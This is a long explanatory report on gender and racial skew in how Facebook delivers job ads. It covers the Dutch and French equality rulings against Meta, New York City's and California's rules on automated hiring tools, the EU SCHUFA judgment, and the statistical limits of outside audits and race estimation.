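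| Where the ads ran | Job | Who saw the ad |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Mechanic | 96% men |
| UK | Nursery nurse | 95% women |
| UK | Pilot | 75% men |
| UK | Psychologist | 77% women |
| Six countries together | Mechanic | 90.9% men |
| Six countries together | Preschool teacher | 78.6% women |
| Netherlands | Receptionist | 97% women |
| Netherlands | Chef | 79% men |

The pooled figures include ads in the UK, so they may not be independent of the first four rows. They also hide differences between countries. In India, only 39% of the people who saw the psychologist ad were women, and the pilot ad had a more balanced audience in South Africa than elsewhere. Facebook's software therefore did not apply the same list of men's and women's jobs everywhere. It may have learned from local behaviour, but these tests cannot show whether it did.

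Like the 2019 job ads, these ads were for different occupations. The difference between the audiences for the mechanic and preschool teacher ads is far too large to come from the mix of people on Facebook that week, but it could partly reflect who has the training for each job. Global Witness did not control for this, whereas the 2021 audit did by comparing ads for delivery drivers at Domino's and Instacart. A researcher would consider this a serious gap in the evidence, but it mattered less in the legal proceedings because Meta had to supply the missing evidence.

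Global Witness also tested Facebook's checks on advertisers. In the UK, it submitted job ads with settings that excluded women or people over 55. Facebook approved the ads, and Global Witness withdrew them before anyone could see them. Meta has since extended its limits on targeting job ads to more than 40 European countries and territories, but these limits do not govern how Facebook delivers the ads.

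### Opinion 2025-17: from skew to presumption

Global Witness first complained to the UK's equality and data protection regulators. In 2023, it and its partners complained to the equality body and the data protection authority in both France and the Netherlands, according to a statement reproduced in the AI Incident Database. In their Dutch petition, Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann asked whether Meta's algorithm made a prohibited distinction by sex or age, according to *Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann file discrimination complaint against Meta*, a notice from their law firm, Prakken d'Oliveira.

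The Institute had already ruled on an algorithm in September 2023, when it told the dating app Breeze that it could, and must, adjust its matching algorithm to prevent discrimination. But Bannor describes Opinion 2025-17, the ruling against Meta, as the first time a big technology company in Europe was held accountable under a national equal treatment law.

Meta was not the employer in any of these ads, so the Institute had to decide whether equality law applied to it. It held that offering job ads on Facebook is a "service" and that service providers must not discriminate by sex (Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in…*). The same reasoning applies whether or not the delivery system counts as AI, and whether its output is a prediction, a ranking or a decision. Meta would still have been providing a service if an employee had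 picked each viewer by hand and produced the same audiences.

Meta argued throughout that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. Meta Platforms Ireland, which manages Facebook's ads in Europe, is based in another country. The Institute still ruled on the ads that Facebook showed to users in the Netherlands. Meta could raise the same objection in court.

The next step was to identify the neutral practice that indirect discrimination requires, which here was the algorithm that selects ads for every user. Its neutrality is not obvious, because Meta acknowledged that a user's gender can be one of the algorithm's data points. Lütz (2026), in the training material for lawyers *Intelligence artificielle, égalité des sexes et discrimination algorithmique*, explains that recruitment software discriminates directly if its built-in criteria automatically exclude women. It discriminates indirectly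 if it lowers a candidate's score for part-time work or family leave, because more women than men have worked part-time or taken family leave.

Facebook's system falls between the two examples. It can use gender itself, but only as one input among many, and it does not completely shut women out of any job. A company can defend indirect discrimination by showing that the practice is a suitable and necessary way to reach a legitimate goal, but European law rarely allows such a defence for direct discrimination. The Institute classified the discrimination as indirect, which left Meta more room to justify its system.

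The case then depended on who had the burden of proof. In most civil cases, the complainant must prove the whole claim, but Dutch equal treatment law builds on EU law, which has a different rule for discrimination. Under Article 19 of Directive 2006/54, the EU's directive on sex equality at work, people who believe they have suffered discrimination need only establish facts from which it may be presumed. The other side must then prove that it did not break the law.

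Suppose a trained mechanic in Utrecht suspects that Facebook rarely shows her job ads from garages. She has no record of the ads she missed, and she cannot see the predictions and bids that decided the auctions. Ordinarily, she would have to prove discrimination herself, and she would probably lose for lack of evidence even if she were right. But a test in which the garage ads reached almost only men can be enough to shift the burden of proof to Meta, which holds the logs.

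The Institute accepted that Global Witness's tests established a presumption of indirect discrimination. The complainants did not have to show how the algorithm worked or which input had caused the skew.

Meta did not rebut the presumption. According to Bannor, the company accepted at the hearing that its algorithm uses age, interests, location and gender to determine who sees which ads. Facebook had answered the UK findings with its usual defence that it tries to show people the ads "they will be most interested in".

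The Institute saw learning from clicks as part of the problem. As MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* explains, a system that learns from what people click on can build a biased profile of a user, which may reinforce stereotypes if nobody monitors it. According to the ruling, as quoted in Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, Meta had not refuted that the gender data point "can promote stereotyping via the algorithm".

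The Institute concluded that Meta had a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping, investigate how much of it occurred, and take measures to neutralize it. Meta had not shown that it did so, and the violation was therefore partly a failure to monitor and investigate. As Prakken d'Oliveira describes it, the duty has no numerical target, unlike the limits on variance in the US housing settlement. That makes it harder to game, but also harder for Meta to know when it has done enough. For example, if 95% of a country's trained mechanics are men, showing a mechanic job ad to an audience that is 80% men might be stereotyping or a large correction for it.

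### No finding on age

Global Witness also found that Facebook showed the ads more to some age groups than to others, but according to Bannor, the Institute made no finding of age discrimination.

EU law protects people less from age discrimination than from sex discrimination. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (2025) explains that EU directives forbid sex discrimination both in employment and in the supply of goods and services, while the directive on age covers only employment. If showing job ads is a service, the rules on sex discrimination easily cover it, but someone complaining of age discrimination has to show that the ads are also part of access to employment. This may not be why the Institute made no finding on age, but the difference could matter in later cases.

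### The French decision

The French complaint came from two women's organizations, Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, working with Global Witness. The Défenseur des droits, an independent public body that handles discrimination complaints, decided it on 10 October 2025.

The Défenseur's conclusion was close to the Dutch one. According to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, the Défenseur found that Facebook's system for job ads "treats users of the Facebook platform differently because of their gender" and that this was indirect discrimination. The quoted words sound more like direct discrimination, which shows how poorly a delivery algorithm fits the traditional distinction between the two. Both kinds are unlawful unless a justification applies, so the Défenseur could rule against Meta without settling which kind this was.

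The decision recommended that Meta Ireland and Facebook France make the display of job ads non-discriminatory and gave them three months to act (NDTV's *Meta Rejects French Rights Watchdog's Ruling Against Algorithm*), or until January 2026 if counted from the date of the decision. Meta publicly rejected the ruling in early November (Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm*), and a spokesperson said the company was assessing its options.

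Little seems to have happened since the French decision. As of early December 2026, there is no public record of Meta changing how it delivers job ads in France in response, or of a court case to make it do so. The Défenseur's annual summary, published in April 2026, does not mention the decision. Anadolu Ajansı's interview in October mentions the three-month deadline but nothing that happened after it.

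### What a court or regulator could do

Meta can ignore both the Dutch ruling and the French decision without breaking any order. Some coverage makes the Dutch ruling sound stronger than it was, such as HCAMag's *Meta engages in gender discrimination on job ad algorithm*, which reports that the Institute "ordered" Meta to change its algorithm.

If someone takes the Dutch case further, however, a court will have to consider the Institute's findings, according to experts cited by Dotto. The court could still disagree with the Institute, for example on jurisdiction. But if it agreed, it could issue an order that Meta would have to obey.

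The Défenseur can also submit observations to courts. It did so in 120 decisions in 2025, compared with 100 that made recommendations, according to its *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* (2026). These observations can influence rulings, but the process can take years. In one case the report describes, the Défenseur issued recommendations in 2016 about the death of Rémi Fraisse, who was killed by a grenade during clashes between protesters and gendarmes. It submitted observations to the European Court of Human Rights in 2022. In February 2025, the court found a violation of the right to life, drawing heavily on the Défenseur's work.

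Data protection law offers a quicker route to a penalty. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to process personal data fairly, and Bannor says the Institute noted in its opinion that fair processing includes not discriminating. Anton Ekker, a Dutch lawyer interviewed by Dotto, thinks the ruling could lead the Dutch data protection authority to fine Meta or order it to change specific algorithms. Global Witness and its partners had already complained to that authority and its French counterpart in 2023. Bannor mentions these complaints in the October 2026 interview, but the article reports no outcome.

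### What effect-based law gains and lacks

The EU's AI Act covers job ads because they are on its list of AI uses, and the duties that follow do not apply until December 2027. The Dutch and French equality bodies needed no such list and could act on ads that ran in early 2023. *Collectief procederen tegen algoritmische discriminatie*, a Dutch article on collective lawsuits, likewise places algorithmic discrimination within existing Dutch and European equal treatment law.

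The concept of a service may also cover ads that the AI Act's list leaves out, such as those for housing or general careers information, because Facebook provides much the same service whatever the ad offers. No European equality body is known to have tested this argument against Meta.

Equality law also has lists, of protected traits and of the areas of life it covers. These lists are why, for example, protection against age discrimination is narrower. Bannor also worries that Facebook could use location to steer people in poorer neighbourhoods towards manual jobs. The main EU directives don't list income as a protected trait, so a complaint would probably have to show that the practice also disadvantaged an ethnic group or another protected group.

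The larger weakness is that the rulings came too late to help women who would have applied for the advertised jobs. The Dutch ruling came almost two years after the Dutch tests, and the French decision came about two and a half years after the French tests. By then, employers had long since filled the vacancies. A ruling can still improve the delivery of later ads.

The shifted burden of proof helps only once a complainant has some facts, so someone also has to run a test. Both cases exist because the campaign group Global Witness had the money and patience to buy ads, and Facebook reported the sex of the people who saw them. Global Witness also ran ads in Ireland, where Meta's European company is based, but its 2023 complaints went only to French and Dutch authorities.

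The AI Act could make those facts easier to obtain. Article 77 lets public bodies that protect fundamental rights demand documents about high-risk systems and, as Lütz notes, get an authority to organize technical tests of them. An equality body could examine how job ads are delivered without relying on ads bought by a campaign group. But these powers cover only high-risk systems, so the equality body would still depend on outsiders to examine a system that delivers only housing ads.

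## Hiring scores, credit scores and ads: oversight by closeness to the decision

The Dutch and French equality bodies did not have to decide how much influence Facebook's algorithm has over whom an employer hires. Under some other laws, whether a system is regulated depends on that kind of influence. These laws cover systems that make or strongly affect a decision about a person, but not systems that act earlier in the process or carry less weight. The EU's AI Act uses this distinction to exempt some preparatory tasks. In New York City, California and EU data protection law, it can determine whether the rules apply at all.

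Job ads are a hard case for such laws. An ad auction directly determines whether each person sees a job ad, with no human review, but it does so before that person has applied for the job.

### New York City's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. Employers must have an independent auditor test such a tool for bias every year, and they must publish the results and tell candidates about the tool, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

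The New York City law defines the tools it covers by both their type of output and its role in the decision. As quoted in Inside Privacy's *NYC Artificial Intelligence Rule to Take Effect July 5, 2023*, a tool must issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation", and the employer must use that output to "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". The same score can therefore fall inside or outside the law, depending on how the employer uses it.

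Under the city's rules, three uses of an output meet this test, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. An employer can rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

Suppose an employer judges applicants on a software score, an interview and a work sample. The law covers the software if the score counts for 40% and the others for 30% each, but not if all three count equally, even though a low score can still keep someone from getting the job. A rejected applicant cannot see these weights.

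Software that writes a page of prose about each applicant could sway a recruiter as much as a score out of 100, but an employer might also argue that it is not covered because prose is not "simplified output". That argument could fail, since the word "including" suggests that the list of outputs is not exhaustive.

### Why job ads fall outside Local Law 144

Ad delivery fits much of this definition. Meta's estimated action rate is a score, and the auction uses it without any human discretion. In that respect, ad delivery is more automated than CV software that a recruiter consults.

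It falls outside the law because it acts before a person applies for the job. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defines "employment decision" broadly in its answers to common questions, to include screening. But it excludes tools that scan a bank of CVs, contact potential candidates or invite applications. The department's reason, as quoted by the employment law firm Littler, is that the law protects candidates, and a candidate is someone who has applied for a position.

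Suppose a company has a model that predicts who would do a job well. It uses the model to rank 500 people in a CV bank and invites the top 50 to apply. It then uses the same model to rank those who apply. Only the second use needs an audit, although the first has already ruled out 450 people.

Employers can at least tell easily whether a tool is used before or after someone applies, because applications are recorded. The law places its duties on employers and employment agencies, so an advertising platform might not have been covered even without the exclusion for outreach.

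### How many employers complied

Few employers have published the documents the law requires. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for these documents. The investigators found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software, and others may have decided that their software did not influence decisions enough to count. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether one was required. Nearly all the audits they found reported good results, perhaps because employers with bad results had more reason to decide that the law did not apply to them.

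Official enforcement has done little to settle the matter. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called it "ineffective" and criticized how the department handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where the department had found one.

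The department agreed to most of the recommendations. No later official review appears to be public, and the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) still cited the Comptroller's findings in August 2026.

Part of the problem is weak enforcement, which could affect any law. But a test based on influence makes enforcement harder, because the employer holds the evidence about how much a score counted. An inspector can check from outside whether a tool produces scores, but not whether a recruiter weighed them against anything else.

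### California's civil rights rules

In 2025, California adopted two sets of rules on automated decisions within three months of each other, one that explicitly includes job advertising and one that explicitly excludes advertising.

California's Civil Rights Council, which writes regulations under the state's civil rights laws, won final approval for its employment rules on June 27, 2025, and they took effect that October. The rules cover any computational process that decides on an "employment benefit", such as a job or a promotion, or "facilitates human decision making" about one, as quoted in Fisher Phillips' *California Regulators Adopt New Discrimination Rules for Automated Decision Systems*. They therefore cover a system that only helps a person decide, however little weight its output carries.

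The rules also list examples of what such systems do, including "Directing job advertisements or other recruiting materials to targeted groups", according to Data Protection Report's *California's anti-employment discrimination regulations now include AI, expand retention requirements* (2025).

These words fit an advertiser's targeting better than a platform's delivery. Meta could argue that when an employer asks for all adults, nobody has directed the ad to a "targeted group". However, the California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) cites "a job advertisement delivery system" that sends cashier ads to women and taxi jobs to Black workers as one reason for the rules. Ali and colleagues found the same patterns on Facebook in 2019, with neutral targeting.

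It is less clear who would be liable. The rules apply to employers and their agents. Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues explain in *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations* that the Council dropped a draft provision that would have extended liability for aiding discrimination to companies that provide or advertise such tools. A court would have to decide whether Meta acts as an employer's agent when it chooses who sees a job ad. The Council also describes the rules as protecting "applicants or employees", and a woman who never saw the ad may struggle to show that she is either.

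### California's privacy rules

The California Privacy Protection Agency enforces the state's consumer privacy law. The California Office of Administrative Law approved the agency's rules on automated decisions on September 22, 2025 (*Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025). Businesses must comply with them from January 1, 2027.

These rules apply only when a business uses technology to make a "significant decision" without human involvement. A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape* explains that a significant decision is one that results in the "provision or denial" of things such as housing, loans, health care and employment opportunities.

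An ad auction has no human involvement, so it is the kind of automation the California Privacy Protection Agency set out to regulate. But by the agency's definition, a significant decision "does not include advertising to a consumer". Its *Final Statement of Reasons* gives one purpose for this exclusion, "to simplify implementation for businesses at this time".

Earlier drafts also covered decisions about "access to" jobs and housing, in addition to their provision or denial, and had separate triggers for profiling people for behavioural advertising and for generating deepfakes. The agency removed all of these. Without the words "access to", job ads might have fallen outside the rules even if the agency had not excluded advertising by name, because an ad tells people about a job rather than providing it.

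The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, which summarizes public comments and the agency's replies, records disagreement over these changes. One commenter called the exclusion of advertising "especially helpful". Others warned that companies would add a token human reviewer to escape the rules, as they believed employers had done under Local Law 144. The agency replied that its definition of human involvement prevents this and that it will keep watching the market.

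| | Civil Rights Council | Privacy agency |
|---|---|---|
| In effect from | October 1, 2025 | January 1, 2026, with automated-decision duties from January 1, 2027 |
| Role of the system | Makes a decision or helps a person make one | Makes a decision without human involvement |
| Advertising | Includes directing job ads to targeted groups | Excludes advertising to a consumer |
| Main duties | Avoid unlawful discrimination; keep records for four years | Assess risks; give notice; let people opt out and obtain information |

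The difference between the two sets of rules probably owes more to the laws behind them than to the agency's stated reason. The Council was interpreting an existing ban on discrimination. Its rules rely on "adverse impact", a term close to disparate impact, so a system's effect on people matters more than its place in the process. To explain algorithmic discrimination, the California Civil Rights Department (2024) quoted a White House document about systems that "contribute to" unjustified treatment or impacts, which a system can do at any stage of the process.

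A broad definition also adds fairly little work under a law of this kind. If a job ad reaches a balanced audience, the employer has little to do beyond keeping records. The privacy rules, by contrast, impose duties on every covered use, whether or not it harms anyone. If they covered all advertising, businesses might have to give people notice and a chance to opt out for running shoe ads as well as job ads.

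That is a good reason to exclude shoe ads but a weak one to exclude job ads. The agency could have excluded all ads except those offering work, housing or credit, three categories that Meta already asks advertisers to declare.

The privacy exclusion does not cancel the Council's rules. Businesses covered by both sets of rules must follow both, according to Fisher Phillips' *New California Regs Will Impact Your AI and Privacy Policies*. A skewed job ad may therefore still be unlawful discrimination in California, but the privacy rules do not give anyone the right to learn how the system chose the ad's audience.

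### When a credit score is itself the decision

Whether there has been a decision also matters in European data protection law, but the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, interpreted the word "decision" more broadly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. The case concerned a German company that predicts how likely people are to repay loans.

A lender turned down a woman, known in the case as OQ, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy in refusing to reveal which factors it used or how it weighted them. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

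Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions about people. The court identified three conditions for it to apply:

- There must be a decision.
- The decision must rest solely on automated processing, which can include profiling.
- It must have legal effects on the person or affect them "similarly significantly".

The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court of Justice held that the concept is broad enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. The German court had found that lenders "draw strongly" on the score, and that a low one led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice concluded that producing the score was in itself a decision about OQ.

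The court also considered what would happen if it treated the score as mere preparation. OQ could not have demanded an explanation from SCHUFA, because SCHUFA would have made no decision. The lender could not have given her one either, because lenders generally do not know how SCHUFA calculates its scores. Dividing the work between two companies would have left her without the protection Article 22 was meant to give.

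Local Law 144 and the judgment both depend on how much weight someone gives a score. But New York's law puts the duty on the employer that uses the score, while the judgment applies to the company that produces it. That company's legal position may therefore depend on how others use the score. If one bank follows it almost automatically and another treats it as a minor factor, the same calculation may be a decision in the first case but not in the second.

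### Could the SCHUFA judgment cover ad delivery?

The court's reasoning about divided work fits job ads well. An employer decides whom to hire, but Meta decides who sees the vacancy. If only the employer's choice counted as a decision, a job-seeker could not demand an explanation from Meta, and the employer could not give her one because it cannot see Meta's predictions or the bids.

Ad delivery also meets the automation condition, since no person reviews the result of an auction. The court's broad concept of a decision could plausibly include choosing which ad to show someone.

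It matters whether a court examines the prediction or the auction. In the original warehouse example, women's lower estimated action rate strongly influenced the auction. In the version with the cosmetics company, the rates were equal and a rival's bid decided the outcome. A court that looked only at the prediction would see a problem only in the first case, while one that treated the auction's choice of ad as the decision could examine both.

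The hardest condition to meet is that the effect must be significant enough. OQ had asked a lender for a loan and been refused, whereas a woman who isn't shown an ad for a warehouse job hasn't asked for anything and may find the vacancy elsewhere. The GDPR's preamble gives "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example of an automated decision, but this may cover only software that rejects applicants.

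EU data protection authorities wrote in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, revised in 2018, that targeted ads usually do not affect people significantly. Their example is an ad for a mainstream fashion shop aimed at women of a certain age in one region. But an ad might have a significant effect, depending on how intrusive the profiling is, what people expect, how the ad reaches them, and whether the advertiser exploits a known vulnerability. Someone in financial trouble who keeps seeing ads for high-interest loans may take out a loan and fall further into debt.

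The guidelines' examples of targeted ads concern people who see an ad, not people who miss one. But elsewhere the guidelines count a decision that denies someone an employment opportunity as significant. A complainant could therefore argue that a system that repeatedly withholds job ads from women denies them opportunities. No court appears to have applied the SCHUFA judgment in this way, and a single missed ad would probably not be enough.

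Even a successful claim might not change who sees job ads. Article 22 allows automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can ask for human intervention and contest the decision. These rights suit someone who knows that a bank has refused them a loan, but they are of little use to a woman who does not know that an ad auction took place. Human review of her case also would not correct a skew across thousands of people.

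### The objection that showing an ad is not a decision

A platform could defend the exclusion of advertising on principle, and not just as a way to simplify compliance. The argument has four premises:

1. Someone makes a decision about a person only when they give or refuse that person something.
2. A platform that does not show someone a job ad refuses them nothing, because they can still apply.
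3. Missing an ad does little harm, since everyone misses most ads.
4. Checks on how employers treat applicants will catch any discrimination that matters.

It would follow that oversight of hiring can begin when people apply.

The idea that a decision must give or refuse something is hard to reconcile with the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA neither granted nor refused loans, but its score largely determined what the lender did. A platform can reply that the lender still refused the loan, whereas nobody refuses anything to a person who isn't shown an ad. That difference explains why a right to contest the decision fits ad delivery badly, but it does not show that the person has lost nothing.

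People who miss an ad can still apply if they hear of the job some other way. How much this helps depends on the employer's other recruiting. If an ad brings in 100 applicants, 90 of them men, and is the only source, men make up 90% of applicants. If a job centre sends another 100, half of them men, that share falls to 70%.

The claim that a missed ad does little harm is less convincing when the same system delivers many job ads. If it shows each ad to 36% of suitable men and 4% of suitable women, then out of 50 ads an average man will see 18 and an average woman two, and neither will notice anything unusual about any one ad.

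Later checks are a poor substitute for overseeing ad delivery, because a person who never sees a vacancy usually leaves no application to check. The premise about these checks matters most, because if they worked, a regulator could ignore the earlier steps with little harm.

### People who never become applicants

Suppose 1,000 people are equally qualified for a job, half of them men and half women. An ad for the job reaches 180 of the men and 20 of the women, and half of each group applies. The employer's software then treats every applicant alike and selects one in five for an interview.

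| Stage | Men | Women | Men's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| See the ad | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Apply | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Get an interview | 18 | 2 | 90% |

An auditor applying Local Law 144 would find no problem with this software. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. Here both rates are 20%, so the ratio is 1, the best possible result. That finding would be accurate, because the software did not discriminate. But the process as a whole can still be unfair when one part of it is fair, as in Dwork and Ilvento's examples.

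Greater interest among women could not have offset the skew in this example. Even if all 20 women who saw the ad had applied, 82% of applicants would still have been men.

The employer could not easily correct the imbalance at the screening stage either. To interview ten men and ten women, it would have to accept every woman and only 11% of the men. The ratio in the audit would fall to 0.11, far below the 0.8 that American employers and regulators often use as a rough warning level. The screening software would look heavily biased against men, and rejected men might have grounds to sue.

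The audit could still provide a clue, because employers must publish the number of applicants in each group along with the ratios. A reader might see that 90 of the 100 applicants were men. This could mean that the ad was shown mostly to men, but the same figures would appear if it had reached equal numbers of men and women and men had been nine times as likely to apply. The reader would need to know who saw the ad to tell these explanations apart.

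## Who can measure the effects of ad delivery

Facebook tells advertisers how many men and women saw their ads, so the employer in that example could see that 90% of its viewers were men. It could not tell whether the cause was Meta's predictions, rivals' bids or the mix of people online that day, and it would have no such figures for race. A rule that judges ad delivery by its effects needs someone with better information than the employer has.

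### What each party can see

| Who | What they can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Advertiser | The cost of its own ads, and the age, sex and location of the people reached | Those people's race; the bids and predictions in each auction |
| Outside auditor | The same reports for ads it buys, plus what it knows about the people on its lists | Full results for other advertisers' ads; bids and predictions |
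| Reviewer in the Meta settlement | Meta's totals for each housing ad with at least 300 impressions | The records behind the totals; what the ads cost |
| EU regulator | Data and explanations that it demands from the platform | Data that the platform never collected |
| Platform | Every bid, prediction and impression | Most users' race, except by estimate; whom employers hire |

The platform can see by far the most, but it also has the most to lose if the results look bad.

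### Limits of outside audits

Outside audits cost money and take years to design. According to *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, some of the researchers behind the 2019 Facebook experiments spent up to $13,000 on a study of political ads. *Having your Privacy Cake and Eating it Too* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2022) points out that Sweeney published the first evidence of biased ad delivery in 2013, but researchers did not isolate the platform's role until 2019 or control for job qualifications until 2021. The 2021 design relied on data about employers' existing staff, so it does not work for housing ads.

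A small set of test ads also cannot show how often the platform skews real employers' ads. Volunteers can help by installing browser extensions that record the ads they see. But these extensions do not work in the phone app, which over 98% of Facebook users use, and they cannot record ads that the platform did not show to the volunteer.

Auditors also need the platform to tolerate their work. Facebook has shut down accounts that New York University researchers used for their Ad Observatory project, and has threatened legal action against researchers who automatically collected data from its pages. Buying ads is safer, but the platform can still reject them, as Facebook did with most of Kaplan and colleagues' poverty-matched ads. The platform can also recognize an audit, since researchers publish their methods and often upload the same state's voter lists.

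In their work on college ads, Imana and colleagues note that outsiders receive only aggregate reports, without the relevance scores they are trying to evaluate. Even a successful paired-ad audit can show only that the platform responded to a difference between two ads, not which model or input was responsible.

### Why the settlement's reviewer could not verify Meta's figures

Guidehouse, the reviewer in the housing settlement, had figures on thousands of real ads that no outside auditor could obtain. Every four months, Meta sent it a file with an entry for each housing ad that had at least 300 impressions. According to Imana and colleagues, each entry listed, by group, the ad's impressions and the past impressions of eligible people, along with Meta's own calculation of the variance. Guidehouse applied the settlement's variance formula to the counts, compared its results with Meta's, and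 calculated the share of ads that met the limits.

This procedure catches arithmetic mistakes but not errors in the counts. Suppose an ad appeared 700 times to men and 300 times to women, the eligible ratio was 50/50, and Meta's file mistakenly listed 520 and 480. Guidehouse would calculate a variance of 0.02, agree with Meta, and pass an ad whose real variance was 0.20.

Guidehouse would have needed Meta's internal records or results from its own test ads to find the mistake, and it had neither. The counts were also approximate, because Meta estimated each eligible audience from a sample with a target size of 6,000 users and added random noise to some figures to protect privacy.

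There is no evidence that Meta falsified anything, but honest errors would pass the same check. Facebook has made such an error before, when it gave outside researchers faulty data through a programme called Social Science One and undermined the studies that used the data. Imana and colleagues therefore recommend that reviewers run test ads, as they themselves did in 2025.

### Estimating race from surname and place

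Meta's figures on race had a further weakness, because the company had to estimate each user's race. It used Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines how common each racial group is among people with a given surname with how the members of each group are spread across the country. For each group, the method multiplies two numbers:

share of people with the surname who belong to the group × share of the group's members who live in the place

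It then scales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black, and a ZIP code is home to 1 in 10,000 white Americans and 3 in 10,000 Black Americans. The products are in the ratio 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 3, or 0.6 to 1.2. Someone with this surname in this ZIP code therefore has a 67% chance of being Black.

To count people by race, an analyst has to turn these probabilities into labels. Meta's system uses a cutoff of 50%, according to Imana and colleagues, so it would label this person Black. It would mislabel one in three such people.

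The researchers applied BISG with the same cutoff to a sample of 100,000 North Carolina voters whose race was on record. About half of the people it labelled Black were not Black, and 18% of those it labelled white were not white. These error rates depend on the population and may differ elsewhere.

### How wrong labels hide a skew

Suppose a platform shows a job ad to 20% of white users and 10% of Black users. An auditor has two lists of 1,000 people each. The list labelled Black includes 400 white people, and the list labelled white includes 100 Black people.

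| List | Black people who see the ad | White people who see the ad | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled Black | 600 × 10% = 60 | 400 × 20% = 80 | 14% |
| Labelled white | 100 × 10% = 10 | 900 × 20% = 180 | 19% |

The true gap is 10 percentage points, but the auditor measures 5, because each list is partly made up of people from the other group. With two groups, the general rule is

measured gap = true gap × (1 − error rate of first list − error rate of second list)

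which here gives 10 × (1 − 0.4 − 0.1) = 5.

Imana and colleagues worked through a similar example using the North Carolina error rates. An auditor targets two ads at 30,000 people, half labelled Black and half labelled white, and each ad reaches about 2,000 of them. The platform delivers one ad evenly but shows the other to Black people at 13% below the normal rate and to white people at 13% above it.

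| | Black share, even ad | Black share, skewed ad | Gap | Z (threshold 1.64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True race | 50% | 43% | 7 points | 4.07 |
| BISG labels | 50% | 48% | 2 points | 1.39 |

With accurate data, the auditor would find clear evidence of skew. With BISG labels, the same platform would pass.

Under the paper's assumptions, wrong labels can shrink a skew but cannot create one. The main one is that delivery depends on people's true race and is unrelated to the labelling errors. That may not hold if the platform's software responds to neighbourhood, which BISG also uses. Imana and colleagues cite a study of Uber users in which using estimated race sometimes overstated a disparity but could still help show its direction.

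An auditor can reduce the errors by labelling a person's race only when its estimated probability exceeds 90%. In simulations with 30,000 people, a 50% cutoff hid skews in which Black people's rate was between 5% and 15% below normal, while a 90% cutoff hid only those between 5% and 8%. But the higher cutoff excludes everyone whose surname and address don't indicate race clearly enough, so the auditor must start with a longer list.

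The researchers also propose a correction that uses known error rates to estimate the true counts from the measured ones. In their example, it raises the gap to about 6 points and Z to 3.73. The corrected gap is a better estimate, but the corrected Z is probably too high. Scaling up a measured gap also scales up any chance variation in it, so the correction cannot make weak evidence strong. The researchers acknowledge that their test also does not account for uncertainty in the error rates.

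These results raise doubts about the settlement's targets for race, because a variance below 10% by estimated race could hide a larger variance by actual race. It is unclear whether Meta's system allows for labelling errors. However, the 2025 evaluation of that system used voters' self-reported race, and racial variance was still below 10% for ads declared as housing. The correction therefore seems to have been real, at least for those ads.

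### Asking the platform for its predictions

In their 2022 paper, Imana and colleagues propose a compromise between an outside audit and full access to a platform's data. A vetted auditor would be able to query the model that predicts how relevant an ad is to each user, which on Meta produces the estimated action rate. The audit has four steps:

1. The auditor uploads an ad and separate lists of people from each group, such as men and women qualified for the job.
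2. The platform calculates a relevance score for everyone on the lists.
3. It counts how many people in each group received each score, adds random noise to every count, and returns the noisy counts.
4. The auditor compares the groups.

The noise is necessary because scores can reveal private information. A high score for an ad about disability insurance, for example, suggests that the person is disabled or cares for someone who is. The proposal uses differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing any one person barely changes the chance of any given result. The size of that change depends on a number called ε (epsilon). The platform draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which looks like a bell curve with a sharp peak. If ε is 0.5, the noise changes each count by about two people on average, so a true count of 40 might come back as 38 or 43.

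Noise makes small groups harder to compare, so the auditor needs more people. Let α be the largest gap the auditor will tolerate between two groups' shares at any one score, and δ the accepted chance of a wrong answer. With g groups and s possible scores, the number of qualified people needed in each group is

- without noise: (2 ÷ α²) × ln(2gs ÷ δ)
- with noise: (8 ÷ α²) × ln(3gs ÷ δ)

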